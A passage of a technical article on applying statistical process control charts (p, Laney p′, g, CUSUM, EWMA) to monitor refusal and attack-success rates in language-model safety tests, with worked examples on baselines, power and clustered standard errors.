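| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | 16 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |

Each estimate comes from a single pair of runs, so it is rough. The models also ran at temperature zero. At higher temperatures more prompts would flip, and the values in the two columns would be closer together.

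Still, the binomial limits would have missed a regression that the study found. Its main experiment tested a serving shortcut that speeds up a model by running fewer of its subnetworks for each word. The shortcut raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's attack success rate by 6.6 points, according to the automatic judge. Binomial limits for that model would be 6.8 points from the centre line, just too wide to flag the rise. Limits based on the flips would be 2.7 points from the centre line and would have flagged it. Human annotators measured a smaller rise, of 2.5 points for clearly harmful responses and 4.7 points with partial answers included, which binomial limits would also have missed.

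### Two questions, two standard errors

Binomial limits include the uncertainty that comes from the team's choice of prompts. That uncertainty matters when a developer wants to state how often attacks of a certain kind succeed, because its 400 prompts are a sample from a much larger population. With one response per prompt, the binomial standard error is the right one for such a claim.

With several responses per prompt, it isn't right for either question. In the example with 16 unstable prompts, the standard errors, in percentage points, are:

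| Responses per prompt | Same prompts, next run | New prompts of the same kind | Binomial formula, all responses pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Repeating the same prompts quickly reduces the noise between runs, but the team learns almost nothing about prompts it never sent. If the team pools all 4,000 responses as if each came from a different prompt, the standard error is too large for detecting a change on the same prompts and less than half the correct size for a claim about new ones.

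*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of about this size in a test of coding ability, in which 16 models each attempted 99 programming problems five times. The pooled binomial interval was typically 1.96 times too wide for performance on those 99 problems and 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new ones. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

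A control chart is meant to show whether the system has changed since the baseline, so the relevant noise is the run-to-run variance on a fixed set of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that reporting this noise alone is usually not enough, because people care about an ability and not about one list of questions. That is a good rule for comparing models on a leaderboard, but a control chart has a narrower purpose. Its alarms, or the lack of them, apply only to the prompts in the test, so it can't detect an update that weakens refusals on a subject the test doesn't cover, wherever the limits are set.

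To calculate the fixed-prompt variance, a team needs at least two baseline runs with a stored label for every prompt. With K runs, the estimated variance of a single run is the sum of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × K/(K − 1) over all prompts, divided by n², where p̂ᵢ is the observed success rate on prompt i. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the small number of runs. If the team stores only the overall rates, its estimate will be much less precise. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the variance of the estimated run-to-run variance was about 500 times larger when the estimate used the five overall scores instead of the individual answers.

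That advantage depends on the answers being independent. Wang points out that the calculation fails when one random event affects many questions at once, as the random seed of a training run does. An overloaded server or a change in the judge could similarly affect many answers in a safety test, and the prompt-level formula would then underestimate how much the readings vary.

### When readings vary too much

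If the underlying rate varies from run to run with standard deviation τ, the variance of a reading is the sampling variance plus τ². Adding prompts reduces the sampling variance but not τ². So τ may not matter in a small test, but it can account for most of the variance in a large one, where limits based on sampling variance alone are very narrow.

For example, suppose the 2% attack success rate varies by 0.2 points from day to day. With 400 prompts, sampling noise of 0.7 points hides this drift. With 40,000 different prompts, the binomial standard error is 0.07 points, and about one reading in three would fall outside the limits even though nobody had changed anything.

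Factories with very large samples have this problem. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* describes a circuit-board plant that inspected between 200,000 and 400,000 strips a day. On an ordinary p-chart, 23 of the first 25 days were outside the limits, and the engineers could not find a specific cause for any of them.

The evidence that hosted language models vary from day to day is mixed. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score had no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of its variance and together moved it by up to 14% of the full scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, but they could not check this from outside. They also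 used only one problem, which was unrelated to safety.

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to a hosted model that ranked ten candidate answers. Agreement between rankings was almost the same across days (0.800) as within a day (0.805), although same-day agreement was lower on one of the later test days. Server load had a much larger effect. When they ran a model on their own server, with software designed to prevent batching from affecting the results, other simultaneous requests still raised disagreement 8.4-fold.

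Variation can be much larger than either study suggests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which differences in infrastructure produced standard deviations of up to nine points in accuracy at temperature zero. Tests that search for new attacks in every run, such as the repeated searches against Gemma 2, have a further source of variation because their prompts also change. None of these figures will transfer reliably to another test, so a team has to measure the variation in its own.

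A team can prevent some of the noise by always running a test at the same time each week. If it runs every Monday morning, a weekly cycle affects every reading equally. Moving the test to Saturday night could then shift the readings and look like a change in the model.

### Laney's adjusted chart

Overdispersion is variation beyond what the binomial formula predicts. According to Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, engineers at Western Electric, a telephone equipment maker, knew about it in the 1950s. They ignored the binomial formula and used an individuals chart, which treats each rate as a single measurement and sets the limits from the differences between successive readings. This works well if every run has the same number of prompts, but otherwise it gives a small, noisy run the same limits as a large one.

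Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, combined the two charts in 2002. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each baseline reading to a z-score by subtracting the centre line and dividing by the binomial standard error for that run.
2. Average the absolute differences between successive z-scores and divide by 1.128, which is the average difference between two independent draws from a normal curve with a standard deviation of one. The result is σz.
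3. Multiply the width of the ordinary limits by σz, which gives p̄ ± 3 × σz × √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n).

If the readings vary as the binomial formula predicts, σz is close to 1 and the limits barely change. If σz is 2, the readings vary twice as much as expected and the limits are twice as wide. When every run has the same number of prompts, the limits are the same as those of an individuals chart.

Laney designed the chart for excess variation, but σz can also be less than one, which makes the chart useful for fixed prompt sets. In the example with 16 unstable prompts, a long baseline would give a σz of about 0.71 and reduce the upper limit from 4.1% to 3.5%, without any prompt-level calculation. If the same test also varied between days, σz would reflect the combined effect.

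The adjustment can widen the limits so much that a team accepts a fixable fault as noise. If one of four servers runs an old version of a safety classifier, for example, readings will vary with the server that handles the test. Laney's formula will widen the limits to fit that variation, and the chart will look normal. A team that gets a σz well above one should look for a cause before it accepts the new limits. Comparing σz with the prompt-level estimate can help, because any variation beyond that estimate must come from something that affects many prompts together.

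The p′ study found that the adjusted limits reduced false alarms from overdispersion, but were sometimes so wide that the chart was slow to detect real changes. It also describes Goedhart and Woodall's finding that Laney's method performs poorly when sample sizes differ a lot and the underlying rate also varies. The limits are then too wide for small samples and too narrow for large ones. Safety teams can mostly avoid this by sending the same number of prompts in every run.

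### How many baseline runs

The ten weekly readings on the invented refusal chart are too few to show whether the readings vary more or less than the binomial formula predicts. Their average moving range is 2.9 points, which gives limits of 82.3% and 97.7% and a σz of 1.2, suggesting more variation than predicted. Their ordinary standard deviation is only 1.8 points, which would put the limits at 84.5% and 95.5% and suggests less variation than predicted.

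Textbooks usually recommend 20 to 25 baseline samples, but this leaves the false-alarm rate very uncertain. In the 400-prompt example, with binomial noise, 25 runs would estimate the 2% centre line to within about 0.28 points. Two teams could therefore follow the same procedure on the same unchanged system and set different limits. A team that estimated 1.72% would set its alarm at 15 successes and average 62 runs between false alarms, while a team that estimated 2.28% would set it at 19 and average almost 1,800.

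In the p′ study's simulations, this uncertainty shrank slowly as the baseline grew. For samples of 300 with a 5% failure rate, the true average run length was 366. When simulated users had 50 baseline samples, their average run lengths had a standard deviation of 128. With 1,000 baseline samples, the standard deviation fell to 25. Laney's chart needed about 5,000 samples to reach a similar standard, because it has to estimate σz as well as the centre line. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) reports a lower recommended minimum of 300 readings for an individuals chart. It adds that limits estimated from too little data can raise the chance of an early false alarm even when they increase the average run length.

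Setting limits for very low rates takes even more data. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) examines processes in which most counts are zero. In almost every case it simulated, reliable limits required more than 1,000 baseline observations, and sometimes 5,000 were not enough. A small baseline may contain only zeros. For instance, if attacks succeed once in 10,000 attempts, 25 runs of 400 prompts have a 37% chance of recording no successes. The p-chart formula would then set both limits at zero, and the first success would trigger an alarm.

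Three hundred weekly runs would take almost six years, far longer than most models stay in service. A developer can instead freeze the system and run the test hundreds of times in a few days. This gives a precise centre line and a good estimate of the variation from individual prompts. But these runs don't capture variation between weeks, so some of them have to be spread over different days and levels of server load.

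A reasonable compromise is to start with 20 to 25 runs spread over at least a couple of weeks, treat the limits as provisional, and recalculate them as the team collects more runs from the unchanged system. While the limits are provisional, the team should respond to an alarm by repeating the test before starting a long investigation.

### When to start a new baseline

A model update alone is not a reason to reset the chart. If a developer changes the tone of a model's replies and expects no effect on refusals, it needs the old limits to check that expectation. If the next readings stay within those limits, the developer can keep the same baseline.

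A new baseline is necessary when the developer intended to change the measured rate and has confirmed that the change is acceptable. Suppose a new classifier cuts the attack success rate from 2% to 0.5%. The old upper limit of 4.1% is now too high to be useful, because the rate could quadruple and still be well below it. The team should collect new runs and calculate a new centre line and new limits. Some software, such as the program described in NCSS's *P Charts*, can divide one chart into stages, so the team can keep the old results visible.

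A team that releases an update every three weeks and tests once a week would never finish a 25-run baseline. Instead, it can run the test many times in the first few days to find the new centre line, and use the day-to-day variation from earlier versions until it has enough data on the new one. Using the earlier estimate assumes that the new version runs on similar infrastructure. Until the new limits are set, the team can check for regressions by comparing the new release with the previous one, prompt by prompt.

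Teams should not reset the baseline just because an alarm has no explanation, since doing so would make an undiagnosed regression part of the baseline. To guard against this, they can write down before each update which rates they expect to change, in which direction and by how much.

Repeated resets can also hide a slow decline. If each of five releases lowers the refusal rate by two points and the team resets the chart every time, the rate falls from 90% to 80% and the share of harmful requests that get through doubles. The 200-prompt chart would take about half a year of weekly runs to detect even the first of these drops, so it might never give an alarm. With a specification limit fixed across releases, such as a minimum refusal rate of 85%, the third release would fall below the limit at 84%.

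## What small test sets can and cannot detect

A specification limit helps only if the test is large enough to distinguish one failure rate from another, and many safety tests are too small. Suppose a team sends 200 harmful prompts per run, collects one response to each, and has a long-run rate of 1% harmful responses. A typical run has two failures. The three-sigma upper limit is 3.1%, or 6.2 failures, so the chart gives an alarm at seven.

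If an update doubles the failure rate to 2%, a typical run has four failures, which is still three short of an alarm. The binomial distribution gives the following chances:

| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm per run | Average runs until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 0.43% | 233 |
| 2% | 11% | 9 |
| 3% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 88% | 1.1 |

A team that tests weekly would need about two months, on average, to notice that its system had become twice as likely to produce harmful responses. Lowering the alarm threshold to five failures would let the chart catch the doubling in 37% of runs, but it would also cause a false alarm about once every 19 runs. Results from the unchanged and the worsened system overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well. Even the unchanged system has four or more failures in 14% of runs.

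### What a clean run rules out

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no failures in 200 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A clean run therefore can't show that the rate is below the 1% baseline. A system still at that baseline would have a clean run about 13% of the time.

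Larger tests lower the upper limit on the failure rate, but slowly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that zero failures in 520 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. With zero failures in 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%.

A clean run can still be useful evidence about a particular change. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two possible failure rates. In the 200-prompt test, a clean run is 7.6 times as likely at a 1% failure rate as at 2%, so it is fairly strong evidence against a doubling. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the ratio is only 1.2, and a clean run is almost no evidence against a doubling.

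The usual error bars hide this uncertainty. A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, and with no failures the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends replacing the normal interval on small tests with a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that works better near zero. For two failures in 200, the normal interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, and the Wilson interval from 0.3% to 3.6%. If the true rate is 1%, the normal interval would contain it in only about 86% of runs of the 200-prompt test, mostly because of runs with no failures.

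### How many trials a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size. Suppose a team compares two versions with true failure rates p₁ and p₂, using n independent trials of each. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

A one-sided test at the 5% level calls a rise real when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors above it. Setting the true difference equal to 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors and solving for n gives

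n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes 6.18 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 1,800 trials of each version. With 200 trials of each, the rate would have to rise from 1% to about 5% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a doubling takes about ten times as many trials when failures are a tenth as common, so telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 18,500 trials of each version.

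A long baseline reduces the number of trials the new version needs. If the team already knows the old rate precisely, about 1,000 trials of the new version are enough to detect a doubling from 1%.

Detecting a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per version, and most public test suites are smaller than that. Kaur calculated the power of eight of them to detect this change. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had a power of 19%, and the largest suite, with 2,100, reached only 59%. The calculation doesn't rank the suites by quality, because it uses only their sizes and an assumed failure rate, and a few of them don't measure harmful responses. But it shows that a published improvement from 1% to 0.5% on a few hundred prompts could easily be noise.

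### Repeated prompts and clustered standard errors

Sending the same 200 prompts nine times gives 1,800 trials. The repeats help to detect a change on those 200 prompts but provide little information about other prompts, as the earlier comparison of standard errors showed.

Suppose a team sends each of 200 prompts ten times and gets no failures in the 2,000 responses. By the rule of three, the average failure rate on those prompts is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. For other prompts of the same kind, the limit is still about 1.5%. If the model always answers 1.5% of the harmful requests people might send and always refuses the rest, a random set of 200 requests has a 5% chance of including none that it answers, however often the team repeats them.

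Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses the same point as a formula. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the variance among a model's answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By Miller's formula, no number of answers per question would bring it below 6.6 points.

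The first term is often large in safety tests. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 82% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three tries, and a small group of prompts accounted for most failures.

Clustered standard errors correct the error bars for repeated responses by treating related responses as a group. Miller's version is

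clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where N is the total number of responses, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different responses in the same cluster. When responses in a cluster tend to fail or pass together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they always agree and the clusters are the same size, each cluster counts as a single observation. If they are unrelated, the correction is close to zero.

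A cluster can also consist of different prompts with a common origin, such as paraphrases of one request or many requests inside one jailbreak template. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on a reading test with many questions per passage, but by only 1.10 on another. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of precision in advance with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. For 200 prompts in 20 clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test is about as informative as 105 unrelated prompts.

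*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less precise a score becomes when test problems share sources. A score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they all came from just ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which works on the same principle as clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%, still short of 95% because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. Qiu got closer to 95% by using earlier results on other questions to estimate the correlation between problems from the same source. The correlation was about 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project, so a safety team can't reuse an estimate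 from another kind of test.

Clustered standard errors also don't work when a run has no failures. Every score equals the average, so every term in the formula is zero, and so is the standard error. To account for clustering, a team then has to use the within-cluster correlation from earlier runs that had failures.

Safety test reports don't always give enough detail for these calculations. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which lists four problem cases among 328 prompts with five responses each. Four in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that are problem cases. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

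NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the tested questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A control chart on fixed prompts monitors benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

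### Harder prompts

A team that can't run thousands of prompts can choose prompts on which the model fails more often. Suppose an update doubles the odds of failure (failures per non-failure) on every prompt. A 1% failure rate becomes 2%, but a 30% rate becomes 46%. With 200 prompts at the 30% rate, the upper control limit is 39.7%, and the chance of an alarm in the first run after the update is about 96%, compared with 11% at the 1% rate. Detecting the change by comparing two versions would take about 110 trials of each instead of 1,800.

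Testing with hard prompts assumes that the update affects hard and easy prompts alike. An update that weakens refusals only for plainly worded requests might not change the score on elaborate jailbreaks. An update can also weaken refusals only for elaborate jailbreaks, and the team would then investigate a regression that ordinary users never encounter. Hard prompts also take skill to write, and their failure rate can drift out of the useful range as developers train against known attacks.

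An attack's failure is strong evidence that a model is acceptable only if the attack succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In an illustration by Kaur, one attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. Another campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones, so it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model. Finding out which attacks separate the two groups requires a reference model known to have the problem, and an old release with a documented weakness might serve.

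Wang warns that difficulty cannot replace sample size. If a model solved a famous open problem, one success would be convincing because nobody expected any. But once a hard test produces a mixture of successes and failures, it is as noisy as any other test of its size. Likewise, in safety testing, a single response with working instructions for a weapon needs attention whatever the chart shows, but a rise from 60 failures to 66 on a hard set of 200 is well within the noise.

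### Graded scores

Pass-or-fail labels discard information about near misses. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), for example, grades responses from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity) in each of four harm categories. A chart of the average grade can show a shift in mild failures before serious ones become common.

Whether it does so depends on the kind of regression. In this invented example, only grade 3 counts as a failure on the pass-or-fail chart, and each run has 200 responses:

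| | Before | All grades worsen | Only grade 3 grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Grade 1 | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Grade 2 | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Grade 3 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Average grade | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Chance of an alarm, average grade | about 0.2% | about 77% | 2–3% |
| Chance of an alarm, pass or fail | 0.4% | 11% | 11% |

The graded chart is seven times as likely as the pass-or-fail chart to give an alarm when all responses get worse together. But the pass-or-fail chart is better at detecting an update that turns a few safe responses directly into serious failures, because variation in the mild grades hides that change on the graded chart. A team that adopts grades should therefore keep its pass-or-fail series as well.

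Averaging grades also counts three grade 1 responses as being as bad as one grade 3 response. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) provides Bayesian intervals for any set of weights, so a team can count serious failures more heavily, but someone still has to choose the weights. A graded scale also has more boundaries than pass/fail scoring, which gives judges more chances to make mistakes.

Miller shows that, on a test where the first word of a response settles the answer, using the model's probability of the correct word instead of a sampled answer can cut the variance by two-thirds. Safety tests rarely meet that condition, because a response can open with a warning and then give the harmful instructions.

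Some newer methods try to estimate small probabilities for whole responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partly written responses that seem likely to turn harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds a deliberately unsafe version of the model to help find rare failures. Both need access to the model's internals, so most outside testers can't use them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of queries to the much larger number in deployment, and assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones.

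### Trials between failures

When failures are very rare, most runs have none, so a chart of the failure rate shows mostly zeros. Hospitals have the same problem with rare infections. Walberg and Brustad, in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control* (2019), describe a Norwegian hospital trust that plots the number of operations between serious infections. Engineers call this a g chart, after the geometric distribution. If each trial fails with probability p, the average gap is 1/p trials, so when the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the average gap falls from 100 trials to 50.

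In the 1% example, a g chart that judges each gap between failures on its own gives more frequent false alarms than the ordinary chart and takes longer to detect a doubling of the failure rate. The strongest warning from a single gap is two failures in a row. An unchanged system produces that after 1% of its failures, or once every 10,000 trials on average. After a doubling, it takes 2,500 trials on average. In runs of 200 prompts, that is a false alarm every 50 runs and a detection after 12 or 13. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* quote a hospital project's claim that the g chart has "greater detection power for rare events" than binomial methods, but that isn't true of single gaps in this example.

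Combining gaps works better. Suppose the team counts the trials needed to collect ten failures, and the chart gives an alarm if the count is 470 or less. False alarms are then about as rare as on the ordinary chart, but the average time to detect a doubling falls to about 1,100 trials, or between five and six runs. Most of the gain comes from combining evidence from several runs, which CUSUM charts do more flexibly.

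Gap charts require trials in random order. If the team runs the same prompts in the same order each time, the gaps mainly reflect the positions of the prompts that the model tends to fail, so the team has to shuffle the list or draw new prompts. The chart is also slow to confirm that a system is safe. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the average gap between failures would span 50 runs of 200 prompts.

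### Pooling across harm categories

A team may want a separate failure rate for each kind of harm. Dividing 200 prompts among ten categories leaves 20 in each, and finding no failures among 20 prompts is still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. Partial pooling reduces this uncertainty by combining each category's result with the average across categories, giving the average more weight in smaller categories.

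In a simple version, the team represents what it knows about categories in general as 100 imaginary trials with one failure, and adds these to each category's real results. A category with no failures in 20 real trials then has an estimated failure rate of 1/120, or 0.8%. A category with one failure has a rate of 2/120, or 1.7%, instead of the raw 5%. The estimates vary less because one chance failure changes them only slightly.

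Pooling can also hide a regression that affects only one category. If a category's true failure rate were 1%, three failures in 20 would occur about once in 1,000 times, yet the pooled estimate for this result is only 3.3%. Pooling assumes that the categories resemble each other, and a regression in one category breaks that assumption, so the team should keep checking the raw counts.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this kind of analysis, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, and recommends it for tests with fewer than 20 results. The analysis makes much less difference when there is plenty of data. In one example, a model answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly, and the pooled 95% interval ran from 44% to 49%, almost the same as the ordinary one.

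The method also takes more work than a p-chart because the team has to choose the starting assumptions, fit the model by simulation and check that the simulation has settled. NIST recommends a related family of models. In its tests of 22 language models, these gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but only with additional assumptions about the data.

### Starting without a long baseline

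A self-starting chart compares each new run with all the earlier ones, then adds the new run to the baseline if there is no alarm. Monitoring can begin after two or three runs instead of 25 baseline runs, which suits a system that changes every few weeks.

Early on, however, the chart has little power, because a high reading might mean that the first few runs had unusually few failures by chance. Suppose the first three runs of the 200-prompt test have a total of six failures. To keep the chance of a false alarm near 0.4%, the alarm threshold for the fourth run must be nine failures, instead of the seven that would be enough if the usual failure rate were known to be two per run. The chance of catching a doubling of the failure rate in that run falls from 11% to 2%.

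Bayesian charts can start with more information because they combine new readings with historical data. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes such charts and sets the alarm threshold by simulating many unchanged processes, allowing for uncertainty about the baseline. A team could use results from earlier releases as the historical data, but if the new release has a different failure rate, those results will bias the baseline.

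Every self-starting chart needs an initial period in which the system doesn't change. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls this period the "learning time". A regression that arrives too early can become part of the baseline. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% in the fourth run and the chart misses it for ten runs, the baseline average will be about 1.8%. The chart will then compare a 2% failure rate with a 1.8% baseline, and may never signal the change.

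## Accumulating evidence over many test runs

A p-chart uses only the current run's results to decide whether to raise an alarm, so several slightly bad runs in a row don't make an alarm more likely on the next run. Other charts combine evidence from successive runs, which lets them detect small, lasting changes with fewer prompts.

### The Bernoulli CUSUM

A CUSUM chart keeps a running sum of evidence. The Bernoulli version updates it after every pass or failure. To set it up, a team chooses the baseline failure rate and the higher rate it wants to detect, here 1% and 2%. Each response then gets a score that reflects how much more likely it is at 2% than at 1%:

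- a failure scores ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693
- a pass scores ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.010

After each response, the chart updates the sum:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

About 68 passes cancel one failure, so the sum keeps returning to zero at a 1% failure rate and tends to climb at 2%. For example, a failure raises the sum from 0 to 0.69, and 40 passes lower it to 0.29. A second failure raises it to 0.98, and 100 more passes bring it back to zero.

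The sum can't go below zero. Otherwise, a long good period would build up a large negative total, which a later regression would have to offset before the chart could raise an alarm.

A failure scores 0.703 more than a pass, so a run of 200 prompts with f failures changes the sum by 0.703f − 2.03. In this invented sequence, an update after run 4 doubles the failure rate, and the alarm threshold is 4.8:

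| Run | Failures | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.78 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 5 | +1.49 | 2.27 |
| 7 | 3 | +0.08 | 2.35 |
| 8 | 6 | +2.19 | 4.54 |
| 9 | 4 | +0.78 | 5.32 (alarm) |

The table updates the sum once per run to save space. The CUSUM gives an alarm in the fifth run after the update, but the p-chart gives none because no run has the seven failures needed to trigger one.

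The threshold sets the average run length. At 4.8, an unchanged system has a false alarm about once every 46,600 prompts, the same rate as the p-chart's one in 233 runs. When the failure rate doubles, the CUSUM detects it after about 1,030 prompts on average, and the p-chart after about 1,840. For a team that tests weekly, that is about five weeks with the CUSUM and nine with the p-chart. The CUSUM figure assumes its sum is at zero when the regression begins, which is the slowest case. Raising the threshold by 0.69 would roughly double the time between false alarms and add about 180 prompts to the delay.

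Reynolds and Stoumbos proposed the Bernoulli CUSUM in 1999 and also found that it detects changes substantially faster than a p-chart. They showed that it is equivalent to a CUSUM of the number of trials between failures, which makes it the natural extension of the g chart. Some later researchers reported that the version based on trials between failures detected changes faster. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues traced this apparent advantage to a difference in starting values.

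The CUSUM's advantage disappears for large regressions. If the failure rate jumps from 1% to 5%, both charts usually detect it within about one run.

The CUSUM also needs a more accurate baseline than the p-chart, because it accumulates any error in the baseline along with the evidence. If the baseline is set at 1% but the true rate was 1.2% all along, the CUSUM's average number of prompts between false alarms falls from 46,600 to about 11,000, while the p-chart's falls only to about 18,000. An error of that size is quite possible, since 25 baseline runs of 200 prompts estimate a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

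### Head starts and unequal prompts

Regressions are most likely just after an update, so a team may want the chart to be more sensitive then. It can do this by starting the sum above zero, which is called a head start. Saccucci and colleagues recommend a head start of half the threshold, and report that the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day with head starts.

In the 1% example, when a doubling arrives with the update, a head start of 2.4 reduces the average delay from 1,030 prompts to about 650. The average time to a false alarm falls only slightly, to about 44,000 prompts. But the head start makes false alarms more likely soon after each restart, when an unchanged system has about a 7% chance of reaching the threshold before the sum first returns to zero. A team that restarts the chart for 17 updates a year should expect about one false alarm a year from the head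 starts alone.

The basic CUSUM gives every prompt the same baseline failure rate, which is wrong for most fixed prompt sets. Hospitals have a similar problem because some patients are much sicker than others. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe a risk-adjusted CUSUM that gives each patient a separate baseline risk p. To detect a doubling of the odds of failure, the scores are:

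- failure: ln(2 / (1 + p))
- pass: ln(1 / (1 + p))

When applied to prompts, this gives a failure a score of 0.69 if the model almost never fails the prompt, but only 0.29 if it fails half the time. Passing a prompt that the model fails half the time is also informative, with a score of −0.41. The team needs enough baseline runs to estimate each prompt's failure rate. It should also shuffle the prompts, as with a gap chart.

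With this adjustment, a failure can score at most 0.69, even on a prompt that the model has always refused. If an update makes the model answer a few such prompts every time, comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would reveal the change sooner.

### Exponentially weighted moving averages

An EWMA chart plots a running average in which older results count for less. After each run, the team calculates:

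new average = λ × latest reading + (1 − λ) × old average

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the chart uses only the latest run and is an ordinary control chart. If λ is 0.2, the latest run gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and the last three together about half. A smaller λ gives more weight to older runs, which helps the chart detect small changes but slows its response to large ones. Common choices are between 0.05 and 0.3.

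Averaging reduces noise, so the control limits are closer together. Once the chart has been running for a while, they are

centre line ± L × σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. With λ at 0.2, the square root is one-third. Setting L to 2.86 instead of 3 gives the usual average run length of about 370.

In the first invented example, a system prompt edit lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 86%, and six weekly readings all stayed within the p-chart's limits. The lower limit for an EWMA with these settings is 88.0%. A CUSUM designed for the same drop would need a threshold of about 6.1 to match the p-chart's false-alarm rate. From week 11, when the edit took effect, the charts would have shown:

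| Week | Refusal rate | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 87% | 89.3% | 0.84 |
| 12 | 85% | 88.4% | 3.20 |
| 13 | 88% | 88.3% | 3.28 |
| 14 | 86% | 87.9% (alarm) | 4.88 |
| 15 | 85% | 87.3% | 7.25 (alarm) |

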